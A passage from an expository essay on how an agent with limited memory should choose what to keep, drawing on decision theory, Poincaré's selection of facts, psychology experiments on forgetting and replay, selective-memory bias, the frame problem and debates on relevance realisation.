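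*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) explains that a source's value depends on how much of the information it preserves is relevant to a given decision problem, so measuring the amount of information doesn't solve the problem. A shorter list of goals allows more comparisons. If only the ten rooms matter, the colour of the corridor is irrelevant, and both X1 and X2 rank above X3. But choosing between X1 and X2 still requires weights.

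### Knowledge for its own sake

An agent might want to know things without having a decision to make. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed measuring experiments of this kind by the mutual information between the result and an unknown quantity. This measure comes from Shannon's information theory and depends on what the experimenter knew beforehand. Unlike Blackwell's order, it can compare any two experiments, because it gives each one a number.

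But someone has to choose the unknown quantity. If they choose the complete state of the corridor, then X1, X2 and X3 each score 1 bit. If they choose the pair of door codes, then X3 scores zero, but X1 and X2 still tie.

The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2025) reaches a similar point from epistemology. He considers someone who cares only about having accurate beliefs, and scores those beliefs with rules under which people expect to do best by reporting their honest probabilities. One experiment is at least as good as another if it does at least as well under every such rule. This comparison is closely related to Blackwell's, but Pruss defines it relative to a chosen set of questions. So even someone who cares only about accuracy has to choose which questions to ask, especially if they can't store all the answers.

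### Facts that serve many goals

The weights often need to be only roughly right. Suppose a robot has 100 possible tasks. Knowing where its charging dock is raises its chance of success by 0.1 on every task. Knowing the code to the wine cellar raises it by 0.5 on one task and makes no difference to the rest. The dock's location is then more useful unless fetching wine has more than a fifth of the total weight. Owners can therefore disagree about most of the weights and still agree that the robot should remember where its dock is.

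Richens and colleagues' theorem supports this view by showing that an agent competent at enough long-range goals must have information about how its actions change the world. The mathematician Henri Poincaré gave another reason to expect some facts to be widely useful. His essay on the selection of facts in *Science and Method* (1908) replies to Tolstoy, who thought science for its own sake absurd. Tolstoy argued that nobody can know every fact, so scientists who ignore practical and moral needs must choose on a whim, and their work is no more worthwhile than counting ladybirds.

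Poincaré agreed that scientists have to choose which facts to study. While a scientist discovers one fact, he wrote, billions of billions of others occur in a cubic millimetre of the scientist's body. He thought scientists should prefer facts that are likely to recur, rather than choose by whim or immediate usefulness. Science is possible, he argued, because the real world repeats itself. He imagined a world with 60 billion equally common chemical elements, instead of the 60 he assumed for ours. Every new pebble there would probably be made of something unknown, and whatever people had learned from other pebbles would be useless.

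Whether a fact will recur doesn't depend on anyone's values, and it matters a great deal for a small memory. A general law takes up the same number of bits whether it applies once or a million times. Poincaré argued that once a rule is beyond doubt, the facts that fit it are no longer interesting and the exceptions become important. MemoWM applies a similar principle by omitting what its world model can predict.

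To rank facts, someone has to multiply how often each will come up by how much it will matter, because recurrence alone isn't enough. The fairy lights in the robot's flat repeat their pattern every ten seconds, but nobody needs to know the pattern. The way out is worth remembering even though a fire may happen only once.

Poincaré also compared how a practical person and a scientist measure a curve. The practical person measures only the points needed for a particular job, which may be crowded into one part of the curve. The scientist spaces the points evenly and can then draw the whole curve, which helps with jobs nobody has thought of yet. Even spacing is a good choice when future goals are unknown, but what counts as even depends on the scale. If an engineer tests a loudspeaker at evenly spaced frequencies from 20 to 20,000 hertz, about half the tests fall in the highest of roughly ten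 octaves. A musician would probably space the tests evenly by octave, which puts only about a tenth of them there.

### Keeping every option open

An agent that learns its goal only after filling its memory has good reason to keep as many options open as it can. Empowerment and random-target success are precise measures of how well a memory does this, but their rankings can depend on how one counts the states. Sometimes one memory serves every goal under consideration, so the agent doesn't need to count states.

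The stored comparison of codes is the clearest case. If the agent can test the door it doesn't need, this one bit gets it into every room, whatever q and s are. An owner who cares only about stationery and one who cares only about medicine should therefore choose the same bit. They only have to agree that getting into the rooms matters, since the bit would not help an owner who wanted to know the colour of the corridor.

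If the agent gets only one attempt in total, the owners disagree again:

| Memory | Target behind door 1 | Target behind door 2 | Average if q = 0.8 | Average if q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| X2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| X1 if the corridor is white, X2 if it is grey | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Whether the codes are equal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The rule in the third row uses the colour of the corridor as a coin flip to choose which door's code to store. Whichever door the agent needs, the stored digit is that door's code half the time and no better than a guess otherwise, so the agent succeeds with probability 0.75. No one-bit memory can guarantee more, because 0.75 is the best possible average when the two doors are equally likely.

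An owner who has no idea what q is might reasonably choose this rule. But if q is 0.8, the agent succeeds 15 percentage points less often than it would with X1. Someone still has to decide whether treating the two doors alike matters more than succeeding as often as possible. The rule also treats medicine and stationery alike, which most people would not want.

### Two maps of one city

Goals can determine what a memory should hold without determining what is true. *The Missing Math of Map-Making* discusses a street map of New York that Google makes from photographs. The map leaves out almost everything in the photographs. One commenter used an idea from algebra to explain how such a map can still be accurate. It may merge or omit things, as long as every relation it shows also exists in the territory. For example, a contour map can omit shops and still be accurate if the points it shows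 as higher really are higher.

Another commenter imagined two people who want different maps of the same city. A driver wants to know which streets are passable and doesn't care about the billboards beside them, while an advertising executive might care more about the billboards. The commenter thought this challenged the idea that truth is universal.

It doesn't seem to, because the driver and the executive don't disagree about anything in the city. Each might find the other's map accurate but useless. If the driver's map showed a bridge that didn't exist, it would be wrong even for an executive who never thought about bridges. A third commenter distinguished the intent behind a summary, which determines what the summary leaves out, from the accuracy of the predictions people make with it. The post's author agreed that this was "basically the whole story" and wanted a theory that could cover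 both parts.

Inaccurate maps can be useful too. Many underground maps, for example, distort distances to make connections easier to read. Kukla (2024), in *Maps and the Epistemic Risks of Visual Representation*, discusses a map that would mislead anyone who used it to get around on foot, and argues that its value depends on what we use it for, not on its accuracy. Kukla also argues that map-makers make value-laden choices throughout, including the scale, colours, data sources and categories. Maps that look neutral can be especially misleading because they hide those choices.

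A memory that holds only true facts can still mislead an agent that forgets how it chose them. *The Missing Math of Map-Making* cites an example in which one of two boxes contains a diamond, and the owner of box B hires a clever arguer who writes down every sign in favour of B and none in favour of A. Suppose there are ten signs, each of which points to the right box with probability 0.6, and four favour B while six favour A. A reader who takes the list at face value gets odds of 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, for B. A reader who knows that there were ten signs, and that the arguer omitted those for A, can work out that six are missing and get the correct odds of 2.25 to 1 for A.

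The driver's map doesn't have this problem, because it omits billboards regardless of what they show. A memory that keeps or drops evidence depending on which conclusion the evidence supports will mislead its user unless the user knows the rule for what it keeps. Storing that rule also takes space, though one rule can cover thousands of entries.

### Whether truth depends on what we care about

In 2026, Gordon Seidoh Worley and a reviewer of his book *Fundamental Uncertainty* disagreed about whether goals affect only what people choose to know or also what truth they can know. Worley starts from the Problem of the Criterion. A person needs a reliable test to tell whether a claim is true, but must already know something true to tell whether the test is reliable. People manage this circle by making assumptions that help them achieve their goals, so Worley concludes that the truth we can know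 depends on what we care about. The draft chapter *Fundamental Uncertainty Chapter 7 Why is truth useful* traces nearly everything people care about to survival or reproduction. These two aims would still need weighting because they can conflict, as when Pacific salmon die soon after spawning.

The reviewer, S.K., mostly accepts the circle and the practical assumptions but rejects the conclusion. In S.K.'s view, what we care about determines which parts of our world model we make more detailed, and so what we know, but it doesn't determine what is true. When Worley asked for a fuller argument, S.K. imagined an agent that can explore only one of two branches of a tree, one leading to fact A and the other to fact B. The agent's choice determines which fact it learns, but before it set out, it could have learned either. Worley wasn't sure how to answer, because he couldn't tell whose world model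 was meant to contain the two facts. S.K. had meant that they were in the world itself.

S.K. is right about cases like this, because door 2 still opens only to the right code even if an agent stores X1 and forgets X2. If "the truth that can be known" means the truths a particular agent ends up with, it does depend on what that agent cares about, but S.K. had already granted that. *The Uncertainty That Matters Isn't Fundamental*, which won an essay contest about Worley's book, accepts that truth is grounded in care. *Review of Fundamental Uncertainty* distinguishes uncertainty in the map, in the territory and in the relation between them. In those terms, a small memory makes the map coarser without changing the territory.

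Worley has a stronger case about the assumptions people start from, because two people with different assumptions can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. S.K. replies that evidence usually overwhelms such differences. Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and someone begins with odds of 1,000 to 1 that it is the 40% coin. After 200 tosses with 120 heads, the odds are about 11,000 to 1 that it is the 60% coin. Someone who began equally sure that it was the 60% coin would now agree with them.

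This reply assumes that people can take all the evidence into account. Wilson's agents with four-rung memories can see the same signals and end up disagreeing more. Someone who gives a possibility zero probability also can't be persuaded of it by evidence. S.K. concedes that real agents test only the few hypotheses they formulate, so they may never consider the true one. An agent's interests can therefore leave it with false beliefs, even though they don't change the facts.

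A model can also be useful without being true, like the robot's false model of the rug. But Grimm and colleagues' result implies that an agent with enough different goals would need the true model, whichever goals it started with. That model may not fit into n bits, and an agent that has to use a smaller one needs to know which goals it can accept failing at.

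## How well people choose what to remember

If someone has to decide which goals a memory should serve, people are the obvious candidates. They forget most of what happens to them, so they make similar choices all the time. We can ask whether what they remember depends on how likely they are to need a fact and how much it would then help.

### Forgetting what is unlikely to come up again

People forget quickly at first and then more slowly. In 1991, the psychologists John Anderson and Lael Schooler asked whether the need for information falls in the same way. *How Smart Forgetting Helps Heuristic Inference* (Schooler, Hertwig and Herzog, 2012) describes the comparison, which used three records: who sent emails each day, the words in speech to children, and the words in New York Times headlines. The longer a word had been absent from the headlines, the less likely it was to appear that day,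 and this probability fell along a curve similar to the one for memory. It followed a power function, A·t^(−b), where t is the number of days since the word last appeared, and A and b are constants. If b were 1, the probability would halve between day 1 and day 2 but take until day 4 to halve again.

The match also covers the spacing of repetitions. Anderson and Schooler looked at words that had appeared in headlines exactly twice in 100 days. A word whose two appearances were close together was likely to return within days, but that likelihood soon dropped. The likelihood was steadier for words whose appearances were far apart. Memory behaves similarly. In an experiment by Keppel in 1967, people studied pairs of words eight times, either all in one day or twice a day for four days. The one-day group did better immediately afterwards, but the four-day group did better after eight days. Schooler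 and colleagues compare the code for a hotel safe, which a guest needs often for a week, with the PIN for a bank account.

This is good evidence that forgetting tracks how likely information is to be needed, but usefulness also depends on how much is at stake. The headline counts don't measure stakes, so they can't show whether people hold on to a rarely needed fact that might save their lives. Recency is also a poor guide when needs come in a cycle, as they did for the robot that always discarded the floor plan it was about to use.

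Forgetting can improve some decisions. When people have to say which of two cities is larger and recognise only one, they can choose the one they recognise. Someone who recognises all ten cities on a list can never use this rule, but someone who has forgotten five can use it for 25 of the 45 possible pairs. The rule helps if the forgotten cities tend to be the smaller ones, which is likely because people hear about them less. Schooler and colleagues found the same benefit in simulations.

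### Words that matter for survival

In 2007, James Nairne, Sarah Thompson and Josefa Pandeirada tested whether people remember high-stakes information better. One group of participants imagined being alone in the grasslands of a foreign land, where they had to find food and water and avoid predators. Another group imagined moving to a foreign country. Both groups rated how relevant each word on a list was to their situation, while a third group rated how pleasant the words were. In a surprise memory test, the grasslands group recalled the most words. Other researchers have replicated the result many times.

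Psychologists disagree about why thinking about survival improves recall. Nairne and his colleagues suggested that evolution tuned memory to the problems our ancestors faced. In support, the advantage over pleasantness ratings was no longer significant when researchers changed the grasslands to a city and the predators to attackers. But a scenario with zombies led to better recall than the grasslands did, and one set in outer space did about as well, though our ancestors faced neither. Butler and colleagues suspected that the words happened to suit the survival scenario. When they compared it with a robbery scenario and used words that suited each one equally well, the advantage disappeared. Thinking about survival also makes people "recall" more words that were never on the list, and in some experiments their recall was no more accurate overall.

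These experiments don't show that people can pick out useful facts unaided, because the researchers supplied the situation and nobody had to use the words they recalled. In a study at a farmers' market, which was closer to everyday life, people remembered the locations of high-calorie foods better than those of low-calorie foods. That would have helped a hungry forager, but many modern shoppers might find the locations of low-calorie foods more useful.

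### Gain times need

Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw (2018) proposed a rule that takes account of both need and stakes. It concerns *replay*, in which brain cells that were active as an animal followed a route fire again in sequence, often while the animal rests. Replaying a memory of a state s can improve the animal's estimate Q of how much reward each action there will eventually bring, and so change its policy from π_old to π_new. Mattar and Daw suggested that the brain should give priority to the memory with the highest value of gain(s) × need(s), where

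gain(s) = Σ_a [π_new(a | s) − π_old(a | s)] · Q_new(s, a)

need(s) = Σ_i γ^i · P(the animal is in s after i steps).

Gain is how much better the animal will do each time it reaches s. Need is how often it can expect to be in s, with later visits counting for less because γ is below 1.

Suppose a rat has been turning right at a junction for 6 units of food, and a replay would teach it that turning left now brings 10. The gain is 4, so if the rat's need for that junction is 0.5, the replay is worth 4 × 0.5 = 2. At a second junction, a replay would gain only 1 unit, but the rat's need is 3, so that replay is worth 3 and should come first. If turning left at the first junction brought 5 units instead of 10, the rat would still turn right, so the gain would be zero, however surprising the news. Gain is like the value of information in this way, because both depend on whether learning something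 changes a choice.

In simulations, the rule reproduced two patterns seen in rats. Replay tends to move forwards along the route ahead before a run, when need matters most, and backwards from a reward after the rat receives it, when gain matters most. This suggests that the brain gives some weight to usefulness, but the recordings come from rats, and the rule ranks memories for replay rather than for deletion. An animal also can't know the exact gain from a replay before carrying it out, so a real brain would have to estimate the gain.

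### Keeping a few things in mind

People can control some of what they remember. In one experiment, Woodward and Bjork showed participants a list of words, each followed by an instruction to remember or forget it. They later asked participants to recall all the words, including those they had been told to forget. Participants recalled 23.3% of the words they had been told to remember and 4.7% of the others.

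In *Deciding to Remember*, Suchow and Griffiths worked out how someone should use this control in working memory, which holds the few things a person is actively thinking about. Their model divides a limited resource, similar to attention, into equal units and shares them among the memories. At each step, one randomly chosen unit decays, and the person adds a unit to one memory. A memory that loses its last unit is permanently lost.

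They calculated the best policy for three memories and ten units. It depends on what earns the reward:

- If one strong memory is enough, the person should usually strengthen memories that are already strong. The best policy chooses one with an above-median share of the units 64% of the time.
- If a test might ask about any of the memories, the person should usually rescue the weak ones. The best policy then chooses a memory with an above-median share only 29% of the time.
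- If one memory matters more than the others, the person should always strengthen that one until it is lost.

In simulations, a simpler rule that favours memories by strength or priority reproduced the effects of instructions to remember. It worked less well when the simulated person had only a rough idea of how strong each memory was. But in Woodward and Bjork's experiment the researchers chose the priorities, so the result shows that people can follow priorities but not whether they choose good ones.

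People have more freedom in Minesweeper, a puzzle in which numbers on a grid show how many mines are in the neighbouring squares. In *Decompose, Deduce, and Dispose*, Cheyette, Chen and colleagues first had 114 people solve squares in a fixed order. Those who could see their earlier results stayed accurate or improved as a game went on, while those who had to remember them got worse. In a second experiment, 55 people chose their own order but could see the numbers only through a small movable window. They still got 92% of the squares right on average.

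The researchers fitted a model that accounts for its limited memory by avoiding lines of reasoning that would overload it. In the best fit, the model had 13.8 bits of memory for possible arrangements of mines. It predicted people's moves better than a model with unlimited memory or one that didn't account for its own forgetting. In simulations, the model also made many more errors when it didn't account for forgetting. This is some evidence that people choose problems to suit their memories, at least in a game with clear rules and a score.

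*In search of lost memories*, by Ten, Sakaki and colleagues, reports a preregistered experiment in which 197 people searched a grid of 121 squares for high rewards, with 25 choices per round. Neighbouring squares had similar rewards. In some rounds the rewards stayed on the screen, and in others they vanished after 0.4 seconds. The researchers predicted that people would earn less when the rewards vanished, but found no significant difference overall. People did search closer to their previous choice when the rewards vanished. The researchers explain people's choices with a model in which the precision of a memory depends on how recent it is and how surprising the reward was.

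The effect was small, possibly because the task didn't require much memory. To return to the best square so far, a person has to remember only one position out of 121, which takes seven bits. So the result doesn't show that people would choose well if they had to give up something they needed. Surprise can also be a poor guide to what to remember, as it was in the tests of MemoWM.

These experiments provide little evidence on whether people choose better than programs. A direct test would give both the same material, the same memory budget and the same later tasks. Coding agents, which are AI programs that write software, would suit such a test because many read a file of project notes before they start work, and either a person or a language model can write that file. Researchers could compare files of equal length and include a condition with no file to check whether notes help at all.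 Mehrotra and colleagues compared language models' own notes with a fixed rule for discarding information, but no people took part.

### Why a good memory can still over-react

Some apparent errors of judgement are unavoidable with a small memory. *Optimally Imprecise Memory and Biased Forecasts* (Azeredo da Silveira, Sung and Woodford, 2020) describes a forecaster who sees each new observation clearly but can carry only limited information from one period to the next. The forecaster chooses what to store to make the forecasts as accurate as possible.

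Suppose a baker's daily sales vary at random around a fixed average that the baker doesn't know. Today's sales say nothing about tomorrow's except through what they reveal about the average. A baker with perfect memory would eventually know the average almost exactly and hardly react to a single busy day. A baker with limited memory should store a single number, the current estimate of the average, but will recall it imprecisely. If m is the recalled estimate and y is today's sales, the new estimate is

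m + g(y − m),

where g is the weight given to the news. As the recalled estimate gets less certain, g rises.

We can calculate g from their equations for a baker whose initial uncertainty about the average, measured by its variance, equals the daily variation in sales. Let the daily variance be 1, and let Σ be the variance of the baker's beliefs about the average each morning. Seeing the day's sales reduces it to Σ/(Σ + 1). If n bits of information pass to the next day, imprecise recall raises it again to

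4^(−n) + (1 − 4^(−n)) · Σ/(Σ + 1).

In the long run, the two effects balance at Σ = 2^(−n), which gives g = Σ/(Σ + 1) = 1/(2^n + 1). With one bit, the baker weights today's sales by 1/3, yesterday's by 1/6 and the previous day's by 1/12. If sales are 30 loaves above the recalled estimate, the forecast for tomorrow rises by 10 loaves with one bit and by 3.3 with three bits. To an observer who knows the true average, both bakers over-react even after years of experience, but neither could do better with the same memory.

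Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues compared the model with a laboratory experiment by Afrouzi and others, in which people watched a series of numbers and forecast the next ones. People expected recent changes to last longer than they did, and the error was largest when each number was independent of the last. The model predicts this pattern. Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues fitted it to forecasts one step ahead, and report that the same settings help to explain forecasts two, five and ten steps ahead. But several combinations of memory limit and initial uncertainty fit equally well, so researchers can't tell from this experiment how many bits people carry forward. Afrouzi and others explain the results with a different model of imprecise memory.

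### False beliefs that experience does not correct

People make a different kind of error when they remember some outcomes better than others and don't allow for it. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2024), in *Selective-Memory Equilibrium*, study what such people believe in the long run. In one example, someone passes a test with probability p, always remembers passing, and remembers failing with probability f. If they treat what they recall as everything that happened, their estimate of p approaches

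p / (p + (1 − p)f).

If p is 0.5 and f is 0.8, the estimate approaches 5/9, or about 56%. More tests don't correct the error, because the person forgets the same share of the new failures.

One false belief can lead to another. Suppose this person and a colleague each do half the work on a series of projects, and the projects succeed half the time. The person believes their own half has a success rate of 5/9, so they conclude that the colleague's rate is only 4/9. Fudenberg and colleagues show that if the person then gives the colleague less work, the person's opinion of the colleague gets even worse.

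Studies suggest that people recall their successes more readily than their failures. In an experiment by Zimmermann, people took an IQ test and received three pieces of feedback on how they had done compared with others. All of them could recall the feedback straight away, but a month later, those with negative feedback were about 20% more likely to say they couldn't, even though another answer would have paid better. Walters and Fernbach found that investors were 10% less likely to recall an investment that had lost money than one that had gained. In an experiment by Gödker, Jiao and Smeets, people remembered good investment results too often, became too optimistic, and reinvested in bad investments more often.

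These false beliefs come from selecting by outcome, as the clever arguer did, rather than from forgetting itself. If the person forgot passes and failures at the same rate, the estimate would still approach 50%. Fudenberg and colleagues also show that recalling past situations more readily when they resemble the present one does no lasting harm, provided the person's starting assumptions allow for the truth.

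### Remembering how the memory was selected

An agent may still have good reason to choose what to remember by its outcome. Suppose a stock market crashes on one day in 100, and an investor remembers every crash but only a tenth of the ordinary days. Crashes then make up 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%, of the days the investor recalls. Details of past crashes may be far more useful than those of ordinary days, so this could be an excellent choice. The selection becomes harmful when the investor treats the recalled days as a fair sample and concludes that crashes are nine times as common as they are. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that this kind of bias may help explain why investors seem so averse to risk.

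An agent should therefore also store the rule it used to select its memories. If it recalls 50 passes and 40 failures, and knows that it keeps only 80% of failures, it can divide 40 by 0.8 to get the true number of failures, 50.

A rough idea of the rule may not be enough. In another example from Fudenberg and colleagues, a worker succeeds at 20% of quick jobs, remembers every success and recalls only 3% of failures. The worker can do nothing, do the quick job, or do a careful job that costs more but succeeds more often. Doing nothing is the best choice, and the careful job is the worst. A worker unaware of the bias may settle on the quick job. A worker who knows about the bias but believes that the recall rate for failures is 12% chooses the careful job. Out of 100 quick jobs, this worker recalls 20 successes and on average 2.4 failures, divides 2.4 by 0.12 to get 20 failures, and concludes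 that half of the jobs succeeded. At that success rate, the careful job looks best.

A count of the jobs would prevent this mistake. A worker who remembers 20 successes, and knows that there were 100 jobs and that successes are never forgotten, can work out that the other 80 jobs failed, even without knowing the recall rate. In Fudenberg and colleagues' general model, people can know how many experiences they have forgotten. Applying that model here gives the true success rate of 20%, so their example seems to fit only a worker who doesn't use the count. Keeping a count takes little memory, since 20 bits are enough to count to a million.

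## Whether the choice can be fully formalised

People choose unevenly what to remember, so a designer might hope to replace their judgement with a calculation. Whether that is possible depends on which of three claims the designer has in mind:

- We can state the selection problem exactly.
- We can solve it in practice.
- We can write the exact statement without relying on human judgement.

An argument can defeat one of these claims and leave the others standing.

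### What an exact statement needs

The choice is easy to state exactly once someone supplies the states, the weighted goals, the prior (the probabilities the agent starts with) and the memory budget. If there are finitely many histories, goals and actions, there are finitely many ways to pair a writing rule with a policy, so at least one pair is best. Some problems have no best rule. In the ladder memory, for example, the error keeps falling as δ shrinks towards zero, though it approaches a definite limit. Finding the answer is harder than stating the problem, because the general problem is NP-hard.

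Choosing the four inputs requires human judgement. This is clearest for the goals, since nothing in the two-door example determines how much more medicine matters than stationery. The choice of states depends partly on the goals. A designer can use value equivalence to identify which differences between states a model may ignore, but only after someone has specified the reward.

The memory budget depends on the hardware and on what someone chooses to count as part of the agent. A clock, a note on the wall or the 29 million parameters of a world model could be counted as part of the agent or as outside it.

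The prior is harder to trace. Data can improve it, but the agent needs one before any data arrive. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, is the most ambitious attempt to avoid choosing a prior. Demski and Garrabrant use it as a model of how Alexei reasons. AIXI considers every environment a computer program could produce and gives more probability to those with shorter programs.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so someone still has to choose a language. Given enough data, the choice hardly matters, because a translator between two languages adds only a fixed number of bits. But if the translator takes 100 bits, the priors based on the two languages can disagree about an environment by a factor of up to 2^100. An agent that has to discard most of its data may never overcome such a difference.

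### The regress argument

AIXI is also uncomputable, so no agent inside a computable world could run it. A similar difficulty faces any agent that tries to work out for itself what to keep:

1. To find out exactly how useful a fact is, the agent must compare what it could achieve with and without that fact in every situation it might face.
2. The comparison requires a model of all those situations.
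3. A complete model doesn't fit into n bits, so the agent has to use a smaller one.
4. To decide what the smaller model should leave out, the agent must already know how useful each omission would have been.

Demski and Garrabrant point out that the true world is then missing from the possibilities Emmy considers, so several theoretical guarantees about Bayesian reasoning (updating probabilities as evidence comes in) no longer hold.

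The argument is sound for an agent that has to calculate exact usefulness alone, but a larger process can do the calculation beforehand. In the two-door example, a designer can test all 256 writing rules on a laptop and build the best one into the agent. The rule is a table with eight entries, so it takes eight bits to write down, while the memory it fills is one bit. Those eight bits can go into fixed wiring, and the agent never needs the designer's model. But the designer is also smaller than the world, so the rule is the best one only for the world the designer had in mind.

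An agent can also learn what is useful without modelling why. Suppose it stores X1 for 20 targets and X2 for another 20, goes straight to the door it needs each time, and counts its successes. If the success rate is 0.9 with X1 and 0.6 with X2, X1 will come out ahead about 98% of the time. While learning, the agent needs two five-bit counters but no information about what lies behind the doors. But this method finds only the uses that come up during the trials. If a fact matters on one occasion in 1,000, there is a 96% chance that it won't matter in any of the 40 trials.

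Approximation helps too, because the agent only has to rank the facts. X1 is worth 0.4 and X2 is worth 0.1, so the agent would still choose correctly even if each estimate were wrong by 0.1. But an agent can't estimate how useful a fact is if its model leaves out whatever makes the fact matter, as with the forecast and the boat trained in calm weather.

The regress argument therefore rules out a guarantee that the agent has chosen the best contents for the real world, but the agent may still make a good choice, or even the best choice for a simplified world.

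### The frame problem

The frame problem is an older version of the worry that an agent can't tell what matters without examining everything. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised it in 1969 as a problem in logic. A robot that reasons by formal proof needs to know what its actions leave unchanged as well as what they change. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, that could take nearly 100,000 statements such as "opening the door does not change the colour of the wall". Logicians later found compact ways to say that everything stays the same unless an action changes it. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) traces this history and explains how philosophers widened the problem.

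Daniel Dennett illustrated the wider problem in 1984 with a robot that must rescue its spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, and the robot pulls the wagon out to save the battery. It has the information that the bomb is on the wagon, but it doesn't work out that the bomb will come along.

Its designers then build a robot that deduces the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off while it is still deducing them, just after it has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. Their last robot can label consequences as irrelevant, but its bomb explodes while it is still working through thousands of them to ignore. An agent that inspected every fact before deciding whether to store it would have the same problem.

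Jerry Fodor argued that the problem is more fundamental, because almost anything an agent knows might turn out to bear on anything else. Sperber and Wilson (1996) report in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory* that he called it "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". One of his examples is the "fridgeon", any particle that exists while his fridge is running. When he switches the fridge off, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon. A robot would be foolish to track this, but fridgeons are as well defined in its logic as anything else.

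Information theory deals with fridgeons fairly easily. Those billions of facts all depend on whether the fridge is on, so a single bit is a sufficient statistic for them. But information theory doesn't answer Fodor's more general point, because an agent may not know that two facts are connected until it learns a third.

Learned systems can often handle such connections without explicit rules about relevance. Training shapes which inputs affect a network's output, so the network doesn't have to identify and reject the irrelevant ones one by one. *Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, R3CON, which uses language models to answer questions about document collections too large for a model to read at once.

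One of their questions is how many people Dracula kills in Bram Stoker's novel, which consists of letters, diaries, newspaper cuttings and a ship's log. A newspaper reports an unidentified body tied to a ship's helm. This detail becomes important only when combined with the log, where the captain writes in his last entry that he plans to tie his hands to the wheel.

R3CON summarises each document in light of the question, then summarises each one again using the first summaries of all the others. It leaves out the document's own first summary, which might have missed relevant details. On the second pass, it identifies the body as the captain's. R3CON found all 13 victims, while nine rival systems failed on the deaths aboard the ship. One rival, MemAgent, kept running notes as it read and dropped the deaths from them before it reached the evidence that Dracula was on board. On two benchmarks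 of questions about large collections, R3CON beat the strongest rival by 20 and 8 percentage points.

These results are good evidence that a program can find relevant facts even when no single document is enough to show their relevance. They are weaker evidence about limited memory, because R3CON is given the question before it starts and can reopen any document. An agent that has already deleted the newspaper report cannot reopen it, and MemAgent has the same limitation with text it has discarded.

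Some philosophers think even very capable systems leave the frame problem unexplained. *What active inference still can't do* (2025) argues that no framework in cognitive science has solved the problem of relevance, including active inference, which treats perception and action as ways of reducing surprise. Sperber and Wilson conceded in 1996 that their own theory of relevance doesn't solve Fodor's problem either, but thought Fodor's version deserved less attention than it got. They asked instead how a mind that can't know in advance what will be relevant can have expectations that are at least not arbitrary.

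Evolution may supply some of those expectations. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes values as "relevance filters" that direct attention before any reasoning starts. For example, an unpleasant taste is an implicit prediction that the food will make you ill. To choose what to store, an agent may need only expectations that are right often enough. Fodor's problem is a strong objection to the claim that a small memory will never miss a connection.

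### Relevance realisation

Theologitis and colleagues based their design on a theory of cognition called *relevance realisation*, which the psychologist John Vervaeke and others proposed in 2012. Vervaeke is among the researchers who argue that no program can fully capture this process. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) distinguish "small worlds", where someone has already defined every problem, from the "large world" in which organisms live. They argue that an organism has to turn an ill-defined situation into a well-defined problem before it can calculate anything, and that no calculation can perform this step because every calculation starts from a well-defined problem.

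They first argue that nobody can list in advance all the features of the world that might be relevant, because there may be no fixed collection of features to define. They don't rely only on the number of features being infinite, since they grant that physicists can define infinite-dimensional spaces with a few axioms.

But an agent with finite sensors can store only what its sensors distinguish. If each observation takes one of 256 values, there are 2^80 possible histories of ten observations, and every deterministic n-bit memory sorts these histories into 2^n groups. The list of options is therefore enormous but definite. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that someone or something had to choose the sensors, and they ask how a limited being comes to have the channels it monitors.

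They also argue that there can be no general theory of relevant features because these features have no property in common. This doesn't follow if relevance is a relation between a feature and an agent with particular goals. Keys to different locks can have different shapes, but we can still define a lock's key as whatever opens it. Similarly, we can define how much a fact matters to an agent with given goals by how much worse the agent would do at them if it forgot the fact, though this doesn't determine which goals the agent should have.

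If an agent treats the choice of a problem as another problem to solve, it needs a space of candidate problems to search, then a way to choose that space, and so on. This regress is a good objection to having an agent choose everything by calculation, but it ends if evolution or a designer fixes one of the levels.

The bacterium that Jaeger and colleagues describe seems to end it in this way. It swims towards nutrients and away from toxins because countless generations of trial and error have shaped its responses. Jaeger and colleagues would object that a program with several frames and a rule for switching between them still has one large frame, supplied by its programmer. But this difference in where the frame came from doesn't show that the bacterium chooses better than a program could.

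Jaeger and colleagues support their conclusion by comparing it to Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Gödel proved that if a consistent system of axioms includes enough arithmetic, and a program could list the axioms, then the system can neither prove nor disprove some statements. They ask whether it is surprising that the large world resists formalisation too. The comparison is suggestive, but Gödel's result is about proof in arithmetic and doesn't prevent anyone from ranking a finite set of memories.

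Although their title describes agency and cognition as "fundamentally not computational", they also accept that programs can imitate parts of relevance realisation, and that other researchers have simulated a well-known model of living organisation in a formal language for computation. In a footnote, they say that the issue is formalisability rather than computability. If so, their argument mostly concerns whether we can do without human judgement. It leaves open how well a program can choose after people have set the goals.

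Critics have also attacked the biology behind the argument. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) criticise the idea that all organisms have an agency that physiology, development and natural selection can't explain, calling it theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept, and that applying it to all of life risks attributing a hidden self-awareness to every organism. Philip Ball replied in *A response to ‘Biological agency’* that their target was too broad. DiFrisco and Gawne criticise a general view, so their objections apply only indirectly to what Jaeger and colleagues say about relevance.

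Others accept much of the biology and try to formalise it. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) complain that older computational theories neglect the body, while theories centred on the living body often lack formal detail. They warn against treating agency as an unexplained basic property of life. Their theory represents an organism as a network of probabilities that changes with its history, and they propose measurable signs of agency. If the theory succeeds, it will formally describe at least part of what Jaeger and colleagues consider beyond formalisation.

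Goal-based explanations may be useful even if the underlying process is mechanical. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (Bourrat and Barron, 2026) notes that such explanations can be shorter and take less computation than algorithmic ones. For example, "the cat wants to get out" takes much less memory to store than a model of the cat's brain.

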